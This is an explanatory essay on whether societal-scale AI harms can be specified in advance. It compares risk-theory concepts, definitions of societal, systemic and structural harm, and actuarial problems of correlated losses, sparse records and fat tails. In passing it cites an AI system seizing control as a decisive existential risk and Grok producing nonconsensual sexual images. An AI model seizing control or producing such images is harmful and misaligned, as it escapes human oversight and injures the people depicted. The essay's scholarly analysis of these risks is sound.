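# Specifying societal-scale harms of AI in advance

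## Ordinary risk and what assessing it takes for granted

Specifying a harm in advance means stating, before it happens, what it would consist of. Laws on artificial intelligence and the safety policies of AI companies now refer to societal-scale harms, most of which have never occurred. Can anyone specify these harms in advance, and must anyone do so before a government or company acts? Cases where risk assessment works well are a useful starting point because they show how much an assessor has to know before calculating anything.

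### The vocabulary and the insurer's formula

A hazard is a condition or capability that can lead to harm, such as a frayed cable or a toxic compound. Harm is damage to a person, a thing or an institution. A pathway is the chain of causes that leads from the hazard to the harm. A frayed cable, for example, burns a house down only if it carries current and lies near something flammable. Probability measures how likely the harm is over a stated period, and severity measures how bad it would be. The expected loss is the probability multiplied by the severity. A house worth $200,000 with a 1 in 500 chance of burning down this year has an expected loss of $400. This figure is an average over many houses, so it is more useful to an insurer than to a homeowner.

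Insurers face a stream of such events, so they model the stream. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, a paper on analysing the risks of the most capable AI systems, start from a standard insurance model, the compound Poisson process:

$$X(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{N(t)} Z_i$$

Here X(t) is the total loss up to time t, N(t) is the number of harmful events by then, and Z_i is the size of the loss from the i-th event. To get the total, we count the events, put a price on each, and add up the prices. Both N and Z are random, since nobody knows beforehand how many houses will burn or what each fire will cost. "Poisson" means that events occur independently of one another at a steady average rate, and "compound" means that each event causes a loss of random size. With λ events a year on average and an average loss of μ, the expected total after t years is λtμ.

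The model, as described in *Chapter 7 Aggregate Loss Models* of an actuarial textbook, assumes that individual losses are independent of each other, that they all follow one distribution, and that their sizes do not depend on how many there are. An insurer can therefore estimate frequency from one set of records and severity from another. Carpenter and colleagues, who later build a fuller model of catastrophic AI losses on this formula, point to a more basic requirement. An analyst must be able to write down how large the loss would be if an event happened, which takes some idea of what could go wrong.

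### A drug that injures the liver

Liver injury from new medicines is one of their examples of an ordinary risk. To apply the model to it with invented numbers, suppose a drug injures the liver of 1 patient in 1,000, and doctors prescribe it to 10,000 people. The expected number of injuries is 10. The standard deviation, the usual measure of how far the count strays from its average, is √(10,000 × 0.001 × 0.999), or a little over 3. So the manufacturer should expect about 10 cases, with a roughly three in four chance that the count falls between 7 and 13.

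The estimate also has to include severity. If each case costs exactly $50,000 to treat, the expected total is $500,000, with a standard deviation of about $158,000 that comes entirely from not knowing the number of cases. In practice, costs vary from case to case. If they follow an exponential distribution with the same average (many cheap cases, a few very expensive ones), the expected total stays at $500,000 but the standard deviation rises to about $224,000.

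With a million patients, the count is about 1,000, give or take 32, so the spread shrinks from nearly a third of the average to about 3 percent. The economist Frank Knight (1921) built a theory of profit around this effect in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*. He argued that a businessman who knows every possible outcome and its probability can turn losses over many ventures into a fixed cost. The drug's manufacturer could cover such losses by adding a few cents to the price of each pill.

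The calculation depended on four conditions that do not appear in the formula. First, doctors already understood the injury. Carpenter and colleagues note that doctors know the character and costs of liver damage well, but not the probability that a new drug will cause it at a given dose. Second, doctors can diagnose liver damage with laboratory tests or imaging, so two hospitals will mostly agree on what counts as a case.

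The assessment also relies on there being many patients whose injuries are independent. One patient's liver does not fail because another's did. If all ten injuries had come from a single contaminated batch, "give or take 3" would be badly wrong, because they would amount to one event rather than ten. The number of patients matters because a trial with 1,000 participants would show no liver injury about 37 percent of the time, even though the danger is real. A harm this rare may therefore be discovered only after the drug is on sale, and only if doctors can report it and someone pools the reports.

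Carpenter and colleagues stress that medicine took more than a century to build the shared vocabulary, diagnostic tools and reporting systems it uses to assess risk. They conclude that in fields such as insurance and public health, harms became countable only through institutions designed to count them. If they are right, part of the difficulty with AI may come from missing institutions, which people can build, and only part from the technology.

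### From risk to deep ambiguity

The event space is the set of possible outcomes to which an assessor assigns probabilities. For each patient on the drug, there are two outcomes, injured and not injured. An assessor's position depends heavily on how many of the possible outcomes they can list and whether they have probabilities for them.

Under *risk*, in the strict sense, they have both. In *Radical Uncertainty* (2020), the economists John Kay and Mervyn King class the spin of a roulette wheel as "resolvable" uncertainty because a known probability distribution describes it. For Knight, a situation involved risk if people knew how outcomes were distributed across a group of instances, either by calculation, as with the wheel, or from past statistics, as with the drug.

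Under *Knightian uncertainty*, assessors can list the possible outcomes but have no well-founded probabilities for them. John Maynard Keynes gave the prospect of a European war as an example in 1937, in a passage that Kay (2020) quotes at length in the policy brief *Radical Uncertainty*. There were only two possible outcomes, war or no war, but Keynes wrote of the odds, "We simply do not know." Knight attributed this condition to the uniqueness of the situation. Europe had fought many wars, but there was no set of cases similar enough to 1937 from which to calculate how often war followed.

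Under *deep ambiguity*, assessors cannot list all the outcomes. The science-policy researcher Andy Stirling gives the example of certain halogenated hydrocarbons, which manufacturers and regulators thought were inert and benign until they turned out to attack the ozone layer. In *Precaution in the Governance of Technology*, Stirling (2016) insists that the problem was more than an over-optimistic probability. Nobody expected the outcome or the mechanism behind it, so a risk assessment could not have included them. Knight made a small allowance for this in 1921, when he added to his list of uncertainties a class of occurrences so revolutionary that nobody could fairly call failing to foresee them an error of judgment.

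Carpenter and colleagues place frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, in this last condition. Their paper names several classes of possible AI catastrophe, including attacks on power grids and the design of new pathogens, so the claim is best read as meaning that the list of possible catastrophes is incomplete.

Adding a line for "something nobody has thought of" completes an assessor's list only formally. The assessor could give that line a probability of, say, 5 percent, but the insurer's formula also includes Z, the size of the loss, and there is no sensible way to estimate the loss from an event that nobody has described. Nor could anyone design a test for such an event or tell afterwards whether 5 percent had been a good guess.

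The terminology in this literature is a mess. Kay and King's "radical uncertainty" covers everything that neither looking up a fact nor a known distribution can resolve, including vagueness and ill-defined problems. Carpenter and colleagues borrow the phrase for the narrower case in which people cannot conceive of all the relevant events. Kay and King do say that we often do not know "the kinds of things that might happen", but they are mostly interested in the wide territory between roulette and the unimaginable. Stirling separates knowledge of outcomes from knowledge of probabilities, which produces four conditions:

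| Stirling's term | Outcomes | Probabilities | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Well characterised | Well founded | Road accidents |
| Uncertainty | Well characterised | No firm basis | A European war, seen from 1937 |
| Ambiguity | Disputed | Not the main problem | Whether a new crop should be "safe" or just no worse than existing ones |
| Ignorance | Not fully known | No firm basis | Ozone loss, before its discovery |

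Stirling's category of "ignorance" is close to deep ambiguity. He uses "ambiguity" differently, for disagreement about how to define, measure or weigh an outcome, which can continue after the outcome has happened. He offers the scheme as a heuristic and warns that the four conditions usually occur together.

Even mature fields involve more than ordinary risk. In a 2010 comment in *Nature*, Stirling compared 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of energy technologies. Many reported tiny error ranges or none, yet equally authoritative results differed by many orders of magnitude, enough to support almost any ranking of the technologies. Some of that spread may reflect real differences between the plants and places studied, but a reader of any single study would have seen little sign of it. Stirling accepts that risk methods suit consumer products in normal use, road and airline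 safety statistics, and familiar diseases.

### Whether the missing probabilities can be filled in

Many economists have denied that Knightian uncertainty differs from risk. Kay recounts that Milton Friedman rejected Knight's distinction because, he argued, we may treat people as if they gave a numerical probability to "every conceivable event".

The argument behind this goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey and is based on betting. Suppose someone will pay 60 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar if war breaks out, and also 60 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar if it does not. A bookmaker who sells him both takes $1.20 and pays out exactly one dollar whatever happens. To be safe from such a "Dutch book", a person must bet as though he held consistent probabilities. Daniel Ellsberg explained in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* that if people's choices obeyed constraints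 of this kind, an observer could infer their probabilities from their choices, and perhaps all of Knight's unmeasurable uncertainties would turn out to be measurable.

Ellsberg doubted that people do choose this way. Suppose an urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or green in unknown proportion. When people can bet on either red or blue for the same prize, many pick red, as if they believed there were fewer than 30 blue balls. When the choice is between "red or green" and "blue or green", again for the same prize, many of the same people pick "blue or green", as if they believed there were more than 30 blue balls. No single set of probabilities fits both choices.

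That is evidence about how people behave, and a defender of probabilities can reply that they ought to behave better. *Introduction to the Special Issue on Climate Ethics* summarises a more practical case by the philosopher Dominic Roser, who argues that policy-makers almost always have some subjective probability and should use even a poorly founded one if it is the best available. Kay answers the betting argument by observing that rational people decline most bets and say "I don't know".

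This works for a private person at a racecourse, but less well for a regulator, who must either license a product or refuse it and is in effect betting either way. So Roser has a point where the possible outcomes have already been identified. His argument helps much less with deep ambiguity. Friedman's own wording shows this limit, because an official can be pressed for odds on a war but not on an event that nobody has conceived.

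### The four parts of a specification

So people have to describe something before they can quantify it. Food-safety assessors in Europe follow a similar rule. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, which sets out the European Food Safety Authority's approach, says that uncertainty about a question that assessors have not managed to define well is "literally unquantifiable".

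For a harm, a good description has four parts. It states what would be harmed, by what pathway, how badly, and by what sign people would recognise the harm when it came. The drug example has all of them:

- **What is harmed:** the patient's liver.
- **Pathway:** the patient swallows the drug, and the liver, which has to break it down, suffers damage in the process.
- **Magnitude:** injury costing $50,000 a case on average, with perhaps ten cases among 10,000 patients.
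- **Sign of recognition:** an abnormal laboratory test or scan, which a doctor can record and report.

The four do not include probability, although the estimate of ten cases relies on one. Someone can specify a harm completely and still have no idea how likely it is. Specifying a harm moves it from deep ambiguity to Knightian uncertainty. Moving it from there to risk requires a theory of the process or a record of many cases.

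A partial specification can also be useful. In a book published in March 2020, Kay and King wrote that we must expect an epidemic caused by a virus that does not yet exist. They named what would suffer and roughly how, but gave no magnitude or probability. Kay later argued that it makes no sense to ask, before or after the event, how probable an outbreak in Wuhan in December 2019 had been. That seems right about the particular outbreak but too strong about pandemics in general, since their past frequency is at least a rough guide to their probability. A health ministry could have stocked masks in response to the warning without settling this question.

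## What makes a harm societal in scale

In the drug example, the drug harmed patients' livers, and counting patients measured the total harm. Harm to a society needs a different description. Some writers on AI still count people, and call a harm societal if it affects enough of them. Others look for damage to something people share, such as fair elections, or ask whether a whole system has stopped working.

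A biased hiring model shows why the choice is hard. Suppose a company sells software that scores job applications, and it wrongly rejects 10 percent of the qualified applicants from one ethnic group. If only one firm uses it, the people it rejects can apply elsewhere. Now suppose 100,000 qualified members of the group each apply to five large employers. If each employer uses different software, with the same error rate but unrelated errors, the group suffers about 50,000 wrongful rejections, and on average only one person is wrongly rejected by all five (100,000 × 0.1⁵). If all five use the same software, and it scores a person the same way each time, the total is still about 50,000, but the rejections all fall on the same 10,000 people, who are turned away by every employer.

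As with the contaminated batch of drugs, the losses are no longer independent. But adding them up cannot settle whether something has also happened to the society, beyond what happened to 10,000 of its members. Three other cases help to distinguish the definitions: the same model used by only one firm, a fault in one model of car that kills some of its drivers, and a campaign that uses personal data to manipulate voters in an election.

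### Counting people or naming an interest

The broadest definition comes from Critch and Russell's *TASRA* (2023), a classification of large-scale AI risks. *TASRA* distinguishes societal-scale harm, which occurs at the scale of an entire society, from harm at the scale of individual persons. It also counts harms to individuals and groups as societal-scale "when sufficiently widespread".

One of their fictional stories resembles the hiring case. Employers use a free algorithm to predict whether each applicant will be arrested within a year. People who resemble past offenders cannot find work, and some turn to theft. Police use the same algorithm and concentrate on the unemployed. The algorithm then learns from the new arrests, which makes it harder still for those people to get hired.

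Critch and Russell's definition gives no numerical threshold for societal scale. A car fault that kills twelve people presumably doesn't qualify, but a fault in a car that a third of the country drives might. The lack of a threshold would matter a great deal in a law, but it matters little for their purpose, which is to sort such harms with a decision tree that leaves none out.

In *Beyond the individual*, the legal scholar Smuha (2021) defines harm as a wrongful setback to an interest and classifies harms by whose interest is set back. Individual harm sets back the interests of an identifiable person. Collective harm sets back those of a group and equals the sum of the harms to its members. Societal harm sets back an interest of society at large, which goes "over and above the sum of individual interests".

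Smuha's example is a biased facial recognition system, but the reasoning also applies to hiring. An applicant rejected by a biased system suffers individual harm, and the rejected applicants together suffer collective harm. Everyone else, including people who will never apply for a job, has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally. Smuha counts damage to that interest as a separate, societal harm.

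By this definition, a fault that killed 50,000 drivers would be a collective harm but not a societal one, unless it also damaged something like public trust in road safety. The hiring model at one firm is harder to classify. Smuha's facial recognition example involves a single deployer, which suggests that one biased system could cause societal harm. But she also writes that societal harm typically comes from a widespread or repeated practice. In her account, scale is usually what causes societal harm, but it isn't part of the definition.

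### When individuals cannot or will not complain

Smuha wants a separate category because European law relies mostly on individuals to challenge harmful uses of AI. She gives three reasons why individuals often do not.

The *knowledge gap problem* is that people may be unaware of the harm or unable to prove it. An applicant who hears nothing back does not know that software scored her, let alone that it gave lower scores to people like her. Even if she suspects it, she can rarely show that the score is why she was rejected. The *threshold problem* arises when people do know about the harm but each has too little at stake to sue. A lost interview may be worth a few hundred dollars and a lawsuit costs far more, so no applicant sues, even if their combined losses are huge.

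The *egocentrism problem* arises when a person consents to something for private gain although it also harms others. For example, an applicant may agree to automated scoring in the hope of a faster answer. She gives up her own protection and makes it harder for anyone else to act on her behalf. Consent is an especially weak safeguard in the election case. Even if a person reads and accepts a platform's data collection terms, a campaign can use her data to target someone else or to change a result that binds everyone.

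Pollution raises similar difficulties, and Smuha looks to environmental law for remedies. One is a right, based on the international Aarhus Convention, for members of the public to challenge certain official decisions without showing that they were harmed themselves. She acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect because an oil spill is far easier to measure than damage to the rule of law.

### Systemic risk, from banks to AI

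Economists studied a related problem long before AI. In a bank run, depositors who fear for their money all try to withdraw it at once. Banks often hold less than five percent of their deposits in cash, so even a sound bank may run out. Banks also lend to one another, so one bank's default can leave others unable to pay. Schwarcz (2008) recounts in *Systemic Risk* that about two thousand banks a year failed during the worst of the Great Depression, from 1930 to 1933. The studies he cites disagree about how many failed because other banks had.

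In *What Is Systemic Risk*, Kaufman and Scott (2003) gave a widely cited definition of systemic risk as the probability that an entire system breaks down, "as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts or components". They complained that the term, unlike "fire", had no clear definition. Six years later, *Defining Systemic Risk Operationally*, a chapter on whether regulators could use the concept, described it as still "vague and amorphous".

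Schwarcz's own definition is much narrower. It requires an economic shock to trigger either a chain of failures among markets or institutions or a chain of significant losses to financial institutions, making capital more expensive or harder to get. He excludes downturns that come from normal market swings and warns against using the term as a political label for any large financial failure. None of the four cases meets this definition, which was written for finance.

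Kaufman and Scott's definition is easier to apply elsewhere because it does not depend on money, but it requires a breakdown, so it misses systems that keep running badly. If most large employers share a biased hiring model, the labour market becomes less fair but still matches most people with jobs. An electoral system may also survive manipulation, with the vote taking place and the loser conceding. Many people would consider that the worst outcome, since nobody would correct the result.

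Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, try to fit the concept to AI. They draw four criteria from definitions in finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems:

- **Scale:** the harm affects large parts of a system.
- **Collective harm:** social or institutional functions fail in a way that can exceed the total of the individual harms.
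- **Irreversibility:** people may be unable to undo the harm.
- **Complexity:** interactions between parts let a failure spread in ways that nobody can fully predict.

They give no rule for how many criteria a risk must meet, and some notable cases would fail to meet one. In the "flash crash" of 2010, which Critch and Russell describe, trading algorithms from several companies interacted and took more than a trillion dollars off the value of the US stock market within minutes. The crash was large and complex, but people were able to reverse the damage. Complexity is also an awkward criterion for specifying harms in advance, because if a risk is systemic partly because its spread can't be fully predicted, nobody can fully write down its pathway.

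Hacker and colleagues also distinguish four levels at which systemic risks can arise. At the single-model level, one widely used system can carry the same bias into hiring, lending and content moderation. At the multi-model level, different systems fail together, for example because their developers trained them on similar data. A rejected applicant would then gain little by applying to an employer that uses a different supplier's system.

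The remaining levels concern the platforms and institutions that people build models into. On a large platform, a model can create feedback loops or spread harm to a huge audience, as when the chatbot Grok produced sexual images of people without their consent on the social network X. Inside an institution, a model can entrench old patterns. For instance, policing software trained on biased records may send officers back to the neighbourhoods they already policed most heavily.

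Hacker and colleagues say that a single discriminatory output is not a systemic risk, but that discrimination becomes one when a model repeats it across millions of interactions. The hiring model is therefore a systemic risk if most large employers use it, but not if only one firm does. They also argue that apologies and model updates cannot undo the effects of systematic exclusion, which seems a little strong for hiring. Corrected software would let many of the 10,000 applicants compete for jobs again, although it could not give back the years they had lost.

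### Structural causes and small harms that add up

When Zwetsloot and Dafoe published *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), analysts mostly divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. Both categories focus on one agent, such as a criminal or a careless engineer, who could have made the harm much less likely by behaving differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe add a structural perspective on how harm comes about, for cases where the risk would stay about the same even if one agent behaved differently.

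One historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. Its interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all. On one disputed account, this helped turn defensive decisions into a general war, although nobody had to misuse the railways and the trains worked as intended.

An apparent accident can also have structural causes. When one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a person in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off its emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad next to its competitors. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project.

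"Structural" describes the cause of a harm, whatever its size. A single group that manipulates an election commits misuse, however serious the damage. The problem becomes structural if every party feels compelled to do the same because its rivals might. A harm from a hiring model can be tested by asking whether employers would buy a similar model from a competitor if the vendor withdrew its own. If they would, changing the vendor's behaviour solves little. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later forum post, warns that a category of risks whose structural causes are especially important would have vague boundaries. The warning is fair because malice, error and bad incentives often occur together.

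In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), Kasirzadeh draws a further distinction between two kinds of threat to human civilisation. A *decisive* risk leads to catastrophe through one overwhelming event, such as an AI system seizing control. An *accumulative* risk grows out of smaller harms that interact and gradually weaken a society, until a shock it could once have absorbed causes it to collapse. None of the four cases threatens civilisation by itself, but the same reasoning applies to lesser harms that build up without a decisive event.

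Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) applies similar reasoning to products already on the market. Its *Collective Societal Risks* (2026) examines AI systems that influence what people see and do. Many of these are recommender systems, which choose the posts or products each user sees. The agency argues that a lawful system with only a slight effect on any one person can still change how a population gets information, interprets it and behaves when millions of people use it repeatedly.

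Heidi Lund's analysis gives the example of a social media user who pauses on a weight-loss video. The recommender system treats the pause as a sign of interest and shows more extreme material, while medical advice appears less often. No single post causes the harm. Lund said in an interview on Kommerskollegium's website that existing rules mainly apply when something is illegal or clearly harms an individual. A regulator looking for an illegal post or a defective product may therefore find nothing to act on.

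The evidence does not fully support the argument. Kommerskollegium cites large field experiments, including one on political mobilisation with 61 million people, as proof that algorithmic systems measurably affect behaviour. But it accepts that researchers still disagree about the size and social impact of filter bubbles, in which people mostly see information that matches their existing views. The agency also acknowledges that it is still unclear whether the measured effects are large and lasting enough to need regulation.

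Smuha, whose work Kommerskollegium builds on, defines harm as a *wrongful* setback to an interest. If every recommendation was lawful and the users chose to keep watching, it is unclear who wronged whom. One answer is that lawful conduct can still be wrong, but someone would have to explain what the wrong was.

### The definitions applied to the four cases

The table applies each definition to the same cases. Most of these verdicts are inferences from the definitions' wording, and several depend on details that a short description leaves out.

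| Definition | Biased hiring model at one firm | Same model at most large employers | Fatal fault in one car model | Targeted manipulation of an election |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critch and Russell: societal-scale harm | No | Yes | Only if widespread enough | Yes |
| Smuha: societal harm | Arguable | Yes | No | Yes |
| Kaufman and Scott: systemic risk | No | Only if the labour market breaks down | No | Only if the electoral system breaks down |
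| Schwarcz: systemic risk | No | No | No | No |
| Hacker and colleagues: systemic risk | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe: structural risk | No | If a similar model would replace it | If competitive pressure led to the fault | If rivals feel forced to copy it |
| Kasirzadeh: accumulative risk, applied to lesser harms | No | If exclusions build on one another | No | If repeated campaigns erode trust |
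| Kommerskollegium: cumulative collective risk | No | Poor fit | No | In part |

Kommerskollegium's definition fits the hiring model poorly because it covers systems that influence their users, while hiring software evaluates job applicants. The analysis also focuses on lawful products, so it applies less well to discrimination in hiring, which is often illegal. The election case fits only in part for a similar reason. A recommender system that gradually shapes political opinion belongs in the category, but a deliberate, unlawful campaign is closer to ordinary misuse.

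The car fault could kill more people than the other three cases combined, yet most of the definitions exclude it, which does not make it less serious. Societies already have institutions for this kind of harm. Investigators can count the deaths, trace them to a part and recall the cars, much as doctors can identify and report liver injuries from a drug. The label "societal" is most useful for harms that those institutions would miss.

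### Whether societal interests are only individual ones

Smuha's definition assumes that a society has interests of its own. A sceptic may object that only people can be better or worse off, so a society's interest in equality must be an interest that its members have. On this view, if an assessor adds up what every resident loses, including residents who never apply for a job, the total already includes the societal harm, and listing it separately would count it twice.

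In a 2023 post on a London School of Economics blog, Jun-E Tan agrees that the distinction between collective and societal harm needs clarifying. Tan pictures society as a network in which the dots are people and the lines are the relationships between them. Individual and collective harms damage the dots, while societal harm damages the lines. For example, political advertising about climate change in Europe has reached younger people far more than older ones. The two groups may then argue from different information and come to distrust each other, even if the advertisements did not directly injure anyone. Tan presumes this effect on trust without demonstrating it.

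The sceptic may well be right that relationships matter only because they matter to people, but adding up the direct harms can still miss some of the harm to people. Suppose a campaign deceives 10,000 people into switching their votes. In one country the switched votes decide a close election. In another, the winner leads by two million votes and the deception doesn't affect the result. The direct harms are equal because the same number of people are deceived in the same way, but in the first country millions of other voters also get a government that the campaign chose for them. This extra harm falls on individuals too, but a sum of the deceived voters' losses would leave it out.

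The sceptic may therefore be right that society has no interests beyond those of all its members, but Smuha's legal argument depends only on the weaker claim that a harm can exceed the losses of the people an AI system directly affects. A court that requires each plaintiff to prove a personal loss will overlook a harm spread thinly over millions of others. As Smuha notes about pollution, some of those affected may belong to future generations, who cannot go to court.

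### What depends on the choice

The definitions lead to different decisions about who must act. If the hiring model causes only a large number of individual harms, rejected applicants can seek compensation from employers, together or one by one. If it also damages society's interest in equality, there is a case for letting other people challenge it, even if they never applied for a job, or for giving a public body that task. If the cause is structural, correcting one vendor's software will not be enough, because employers and competing vendors will still have the same incentives.

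Definitions also determine which systems get attention. Hacker and colleagues criticise the EU's AI Act for linking systemic risk to the most advanced models. An older hiring model could fall outside that category even if nearly every large employer used it. A definition that requires a breakdown would also give a regulator no reason to intervene while a system was only getting worse. Critch and Russell's broad definition is the safest for finding possible harms because it excludes the least. But a law that imposes duties or allows lawsuits needs a sharper boundary than "sufficiently widespread".

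None of these definitions is complete. Smuha's is the most helpful on what is harmed, and the work on systemic and structural risk is the most helpful on the pathway. Critch and Russell refer to magnitude but set no threshold. The hardest part to specify is how people would recognise the harm. Smuha suggests breaking an abstract interest such as the rule of law into more concrete elements, as the World Justice Project does in its Rule of Law Index, which scores countries. A falling score could alert a government that something was wrong, but it would not show whether AI was responsible.

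## Where ordinary risk assessment stops working

The manufacturer in the drug example could predict its losses because it had thousands of patients, whose injuries were independent and cost a known amount to treat. A risk that threatens a whole society lacks some or all of these features.

### Losses that arrive together

Suppose 10,000 businesses each have a 1 percent chance of losing $1 million this year. The expected loss is $10,000 per business, but its standard deviation is about $100,000, so many would rather pay an insurer than bear the risk alone. If s is the standard deviation of one business's loss, and r is the correlation between the losses of any two, then the average loss over n businesses has the variance

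$$s^2\left[\frac{1}{n} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right) r\right]$$

The 1/n term reflects each business's own luck, which averages out as n grows. The term with r reflects whatever the businesses have in common, and adding customers does not remove it. With s = 1 and n = 10,000, the standard deviation of the average is 0.01 when r is 0 and about 0.32 when r is 0.1.

If one business suffers the loss, even a correlation of 0.1 raises the chance that any given other business does too from 1 percent to about 11 percent. An insurer that wants to hold the expected loss plus two standard deviations needs about $12,000 per business if the losses are independent, and about $73,000 if they are correlated. Signing up more customers barely helps, because 10,000 businesses correlated to this degree spread the risk only about as well as ten independent ones.

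Shared AI models create this sort of correlation. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) applies the insurance industry's usual criteria to the failure of a model that many companies rely on. The risk meets some of them, since customers can't choose when the model fails, and developers' published reports on past outages give a rough idea of how often to expect one. But every insured company using the model would have grounds to claim at the same time, and a premium that covered the worst case would be more than any customer would plausibly pay.

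Actuaries do have methods for correlated losses. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026), a paper on AI services with capped usage, recommends copulas, which are functions that link separate loss distributions so that extreme losses tend to coincide. But there are no historical losses from AI catastrophes to use in estimating the strength of that link, so analysts have to borrow data from cloud outages and similar incidents. The r in the formula is therefore partly a guess, and in the example above, raising it from 0 to 0.1 multiplied the money needed by six.

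### Too few years to learn from

Suppose people have used a technology widely for three years without a catastrophe, and each year carries the same independent probability p of one. The chance of three clean years is (1 − p)³. At 95 percent confidence, an analyst rejects any value of p that would make such a record less than 5 percent likely. The highest value that survives is given by

$$(1-p)^3 = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3} \approx 0.63$$

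Three years without a catastrophe are therefore compatible with a 63 percent chance of one every year. They are also compatible with no chance, so the record gives no reason to believe the high figure. Counting 36 months instead of three years doesn't narrow the range, because the upper limit on the monthly chance, 8 percent, compounds to the same 63 percent over a year.

Bringing the limit below 1 percent a year would take 299 years without a catastrophe. A drug trial can set a much tighter limit in a few months. If 1,000 patients take a drug and none suffers a liver injury, the upper limit is about 0.3 percent per patient.

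Counting countries or companies instead of years would give an analyst more separate trials only if a catastrophe in one were independent of catastrophes in the others, which is unlikely when they use the same model. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant. Developers release new models every few months and people find new uses for them, so even a long record would mostly describe systems that had gone out of use.

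### Losses without a ceiling

Some risks have a "fat tail", which means that the probability of an outcome falls more slowly than exponentially as the outcome gets more extreme. In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, the economist Robert Pindyck (2010) compares a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed distribution for global warming by the end of the century. He chose them so that both give about a 10 percent chance that warming reaches 4.5°C.

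| Warming of at least | Probability, thin tail | Probability, fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5°C | 10.5% | 10.3% |
| 10°C | 0.67% | 4.1% |
| 20°C | 0.0045% | 1.7% |

Outcomes above 10°C contribute about 4 percent of the expected warming under the thin-tailed distribution and nearly 60 percent under the fat-tailed one. In the fat-tailed case, an analyst who ignored everything with less than a 5 percent chance would therefore miss more than half of the total. Pindyck knows of no data that could show which distribution is right.

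Martin Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that ignorance itself fattens the tail. He asked how much people should give up today to guarantee one more unit of consumption in about two centuries. If today's consumption is 1 and y is the logarithm of future consumption, the amount is

$$E[M] = \beta \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-\eta y} f(y)\,dy$$

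Here β discounts the future, η measures aversion to risk, and f(y) is the probability density of y. As future consumption approaches zero, y goes to minus infinity and the factor e^(−ηy), the value of an extra unit of consumption to people who have almost nothing, grows exponentially.

If y follows a normal distribution with a known standard deviation, f(y) shrinks faster than the other factor grows, and the integral is finite. In practice, people have to estimate the standard deviation from a limited number of observations. Allowing for that uncertainty turns the normal distribution into a Student t distribution, which can look almost the same in the middle but has a fat tail. Its density falls only as a power of y while the other factor grows exponentially, so the integral is infinite. More observations raise the power, but the integral stays infinite for any finite number of them.

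Taken literally, this would mean giving up nearly everything for a little more safety. Weitzman avoids the infinity by assuming a floor below which consumption cannot fall. He ties the floor to a value placed on civilisation, analogous to the value of a statistical life. If that value is 100 times consumption per person and η is 2, the floor is about 1 percent of today's consumption. If it is 1,000 times, the floor is 0.1 percent. His "dismal theorem" is that, however much data people have, the amount they should give up grows without limit as the value placed on civilisation rises.

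In the discussion draft *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, William Nordhaus (2010) objects to the utility function behind this result. A society that followed it would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid no matter how small the chance of a collision. Real societies tolerate tiny chances of disaster when prevention is ruinously expensive.

Pindyck agrees that an extra unit of consumption becomes very valuable as consumption approaches zero, but not infinitely valuable. Once he caps that value, the expected benefit of limiting warming is finite, and the thin tail can justify more spending than the fat one. If the value stops rising at 8°C, for example, its average in his formulas is about 12 times today's level with the thin tail and 11 times with the fat tail. He adds that other catastrophes compete for the same money. If there were twelve, and each seemed worth 10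 percent of GDP to avoid, avoiding them all would take 120 percent of GDP.

Weitzman had anticipated the suggestion of a cap. He thought it would replace infinity with a large number that depends on the cap, and that nobody knows where to set the cap. His reply seems right, although it abandons the most striking version of the theorem. The remaining claim is close to what Nordhaus calls weak tail dominance, in which rare outcomes strongly affect the answer but the answer converges as an analyst includes increasingly rare ones. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to the particular way he had formulated them.

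The evidence for the dismal theorem is mixed. Nordhaus studied falls in output per head in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 and found the tail too thin to produce an infinite result. But a country in crisis could usually trade with others or receive aid from them, so these cases may be a poor guide to a disaster that hits every country at once. *Testing the dismal theorem* examined estimates of the cost of carbon emissions from three climate-economy models. The estimates from two models did not support the theorem, and those from the third supported it only at low discount rates. Earlier published estimates gave it qualified support.

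Economists in this dispute can at least argue about the distribution of one variable, temperature. Carpenter and colleagues note that climate science has other measurable quantities too, including sea level and rates of species extinction. AI has no obvious equivalent, so an analyst worried about unlikely but extreme harms must first decide what to measure.

### Harm that nobody can make good

Expected loss is useful to an insurer because good years can pay for bad ones. That stops working if a loss is permanent, because no good years follow to make up for it. A society with a 1 percent chance of irreversible collapse each year has only a 37 percent chance of getting through a century (0.99¹⁰⁰).

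Irreversibility does not always favour caution, however, because a society can regret acting as well as waiting. Pindyck points out that greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time, but that money spent on insulating homes or redesigning cars also cannot be recovered.

In *World at Risk*, a 2008 lecture, the German sociologist Ulrich Beck argued that modern societies now produce risks that insurance was never designed for. He said that the causes and consequences of global risks cross borders and generations, that nobody can calculate the consequences, and that no payment can make good the damage. Climate change, if irrevocable, was one of his examples. Following the French scholar François Ewald, Beck argued that precaution then replaces compensation, because compensation comes too late. Sørensen (2018), in *Ulrich Beck*, puts these incalculable and uninsurable risks at the centre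 of Beck's theory.

To extend Beck's point, compensation works only if money is an acceptable substitute for what was lost and someone is still able to pay. After a flood, premiums and taxes from dry regions can rebuild the flooded one. If a disaster damages every region, a government can move the losses around but has no undamaged region to tax. After a corrupted election, plenty of people may be able to pay, but it is hard to say what sum would compensate voters for four years under the wrong government.

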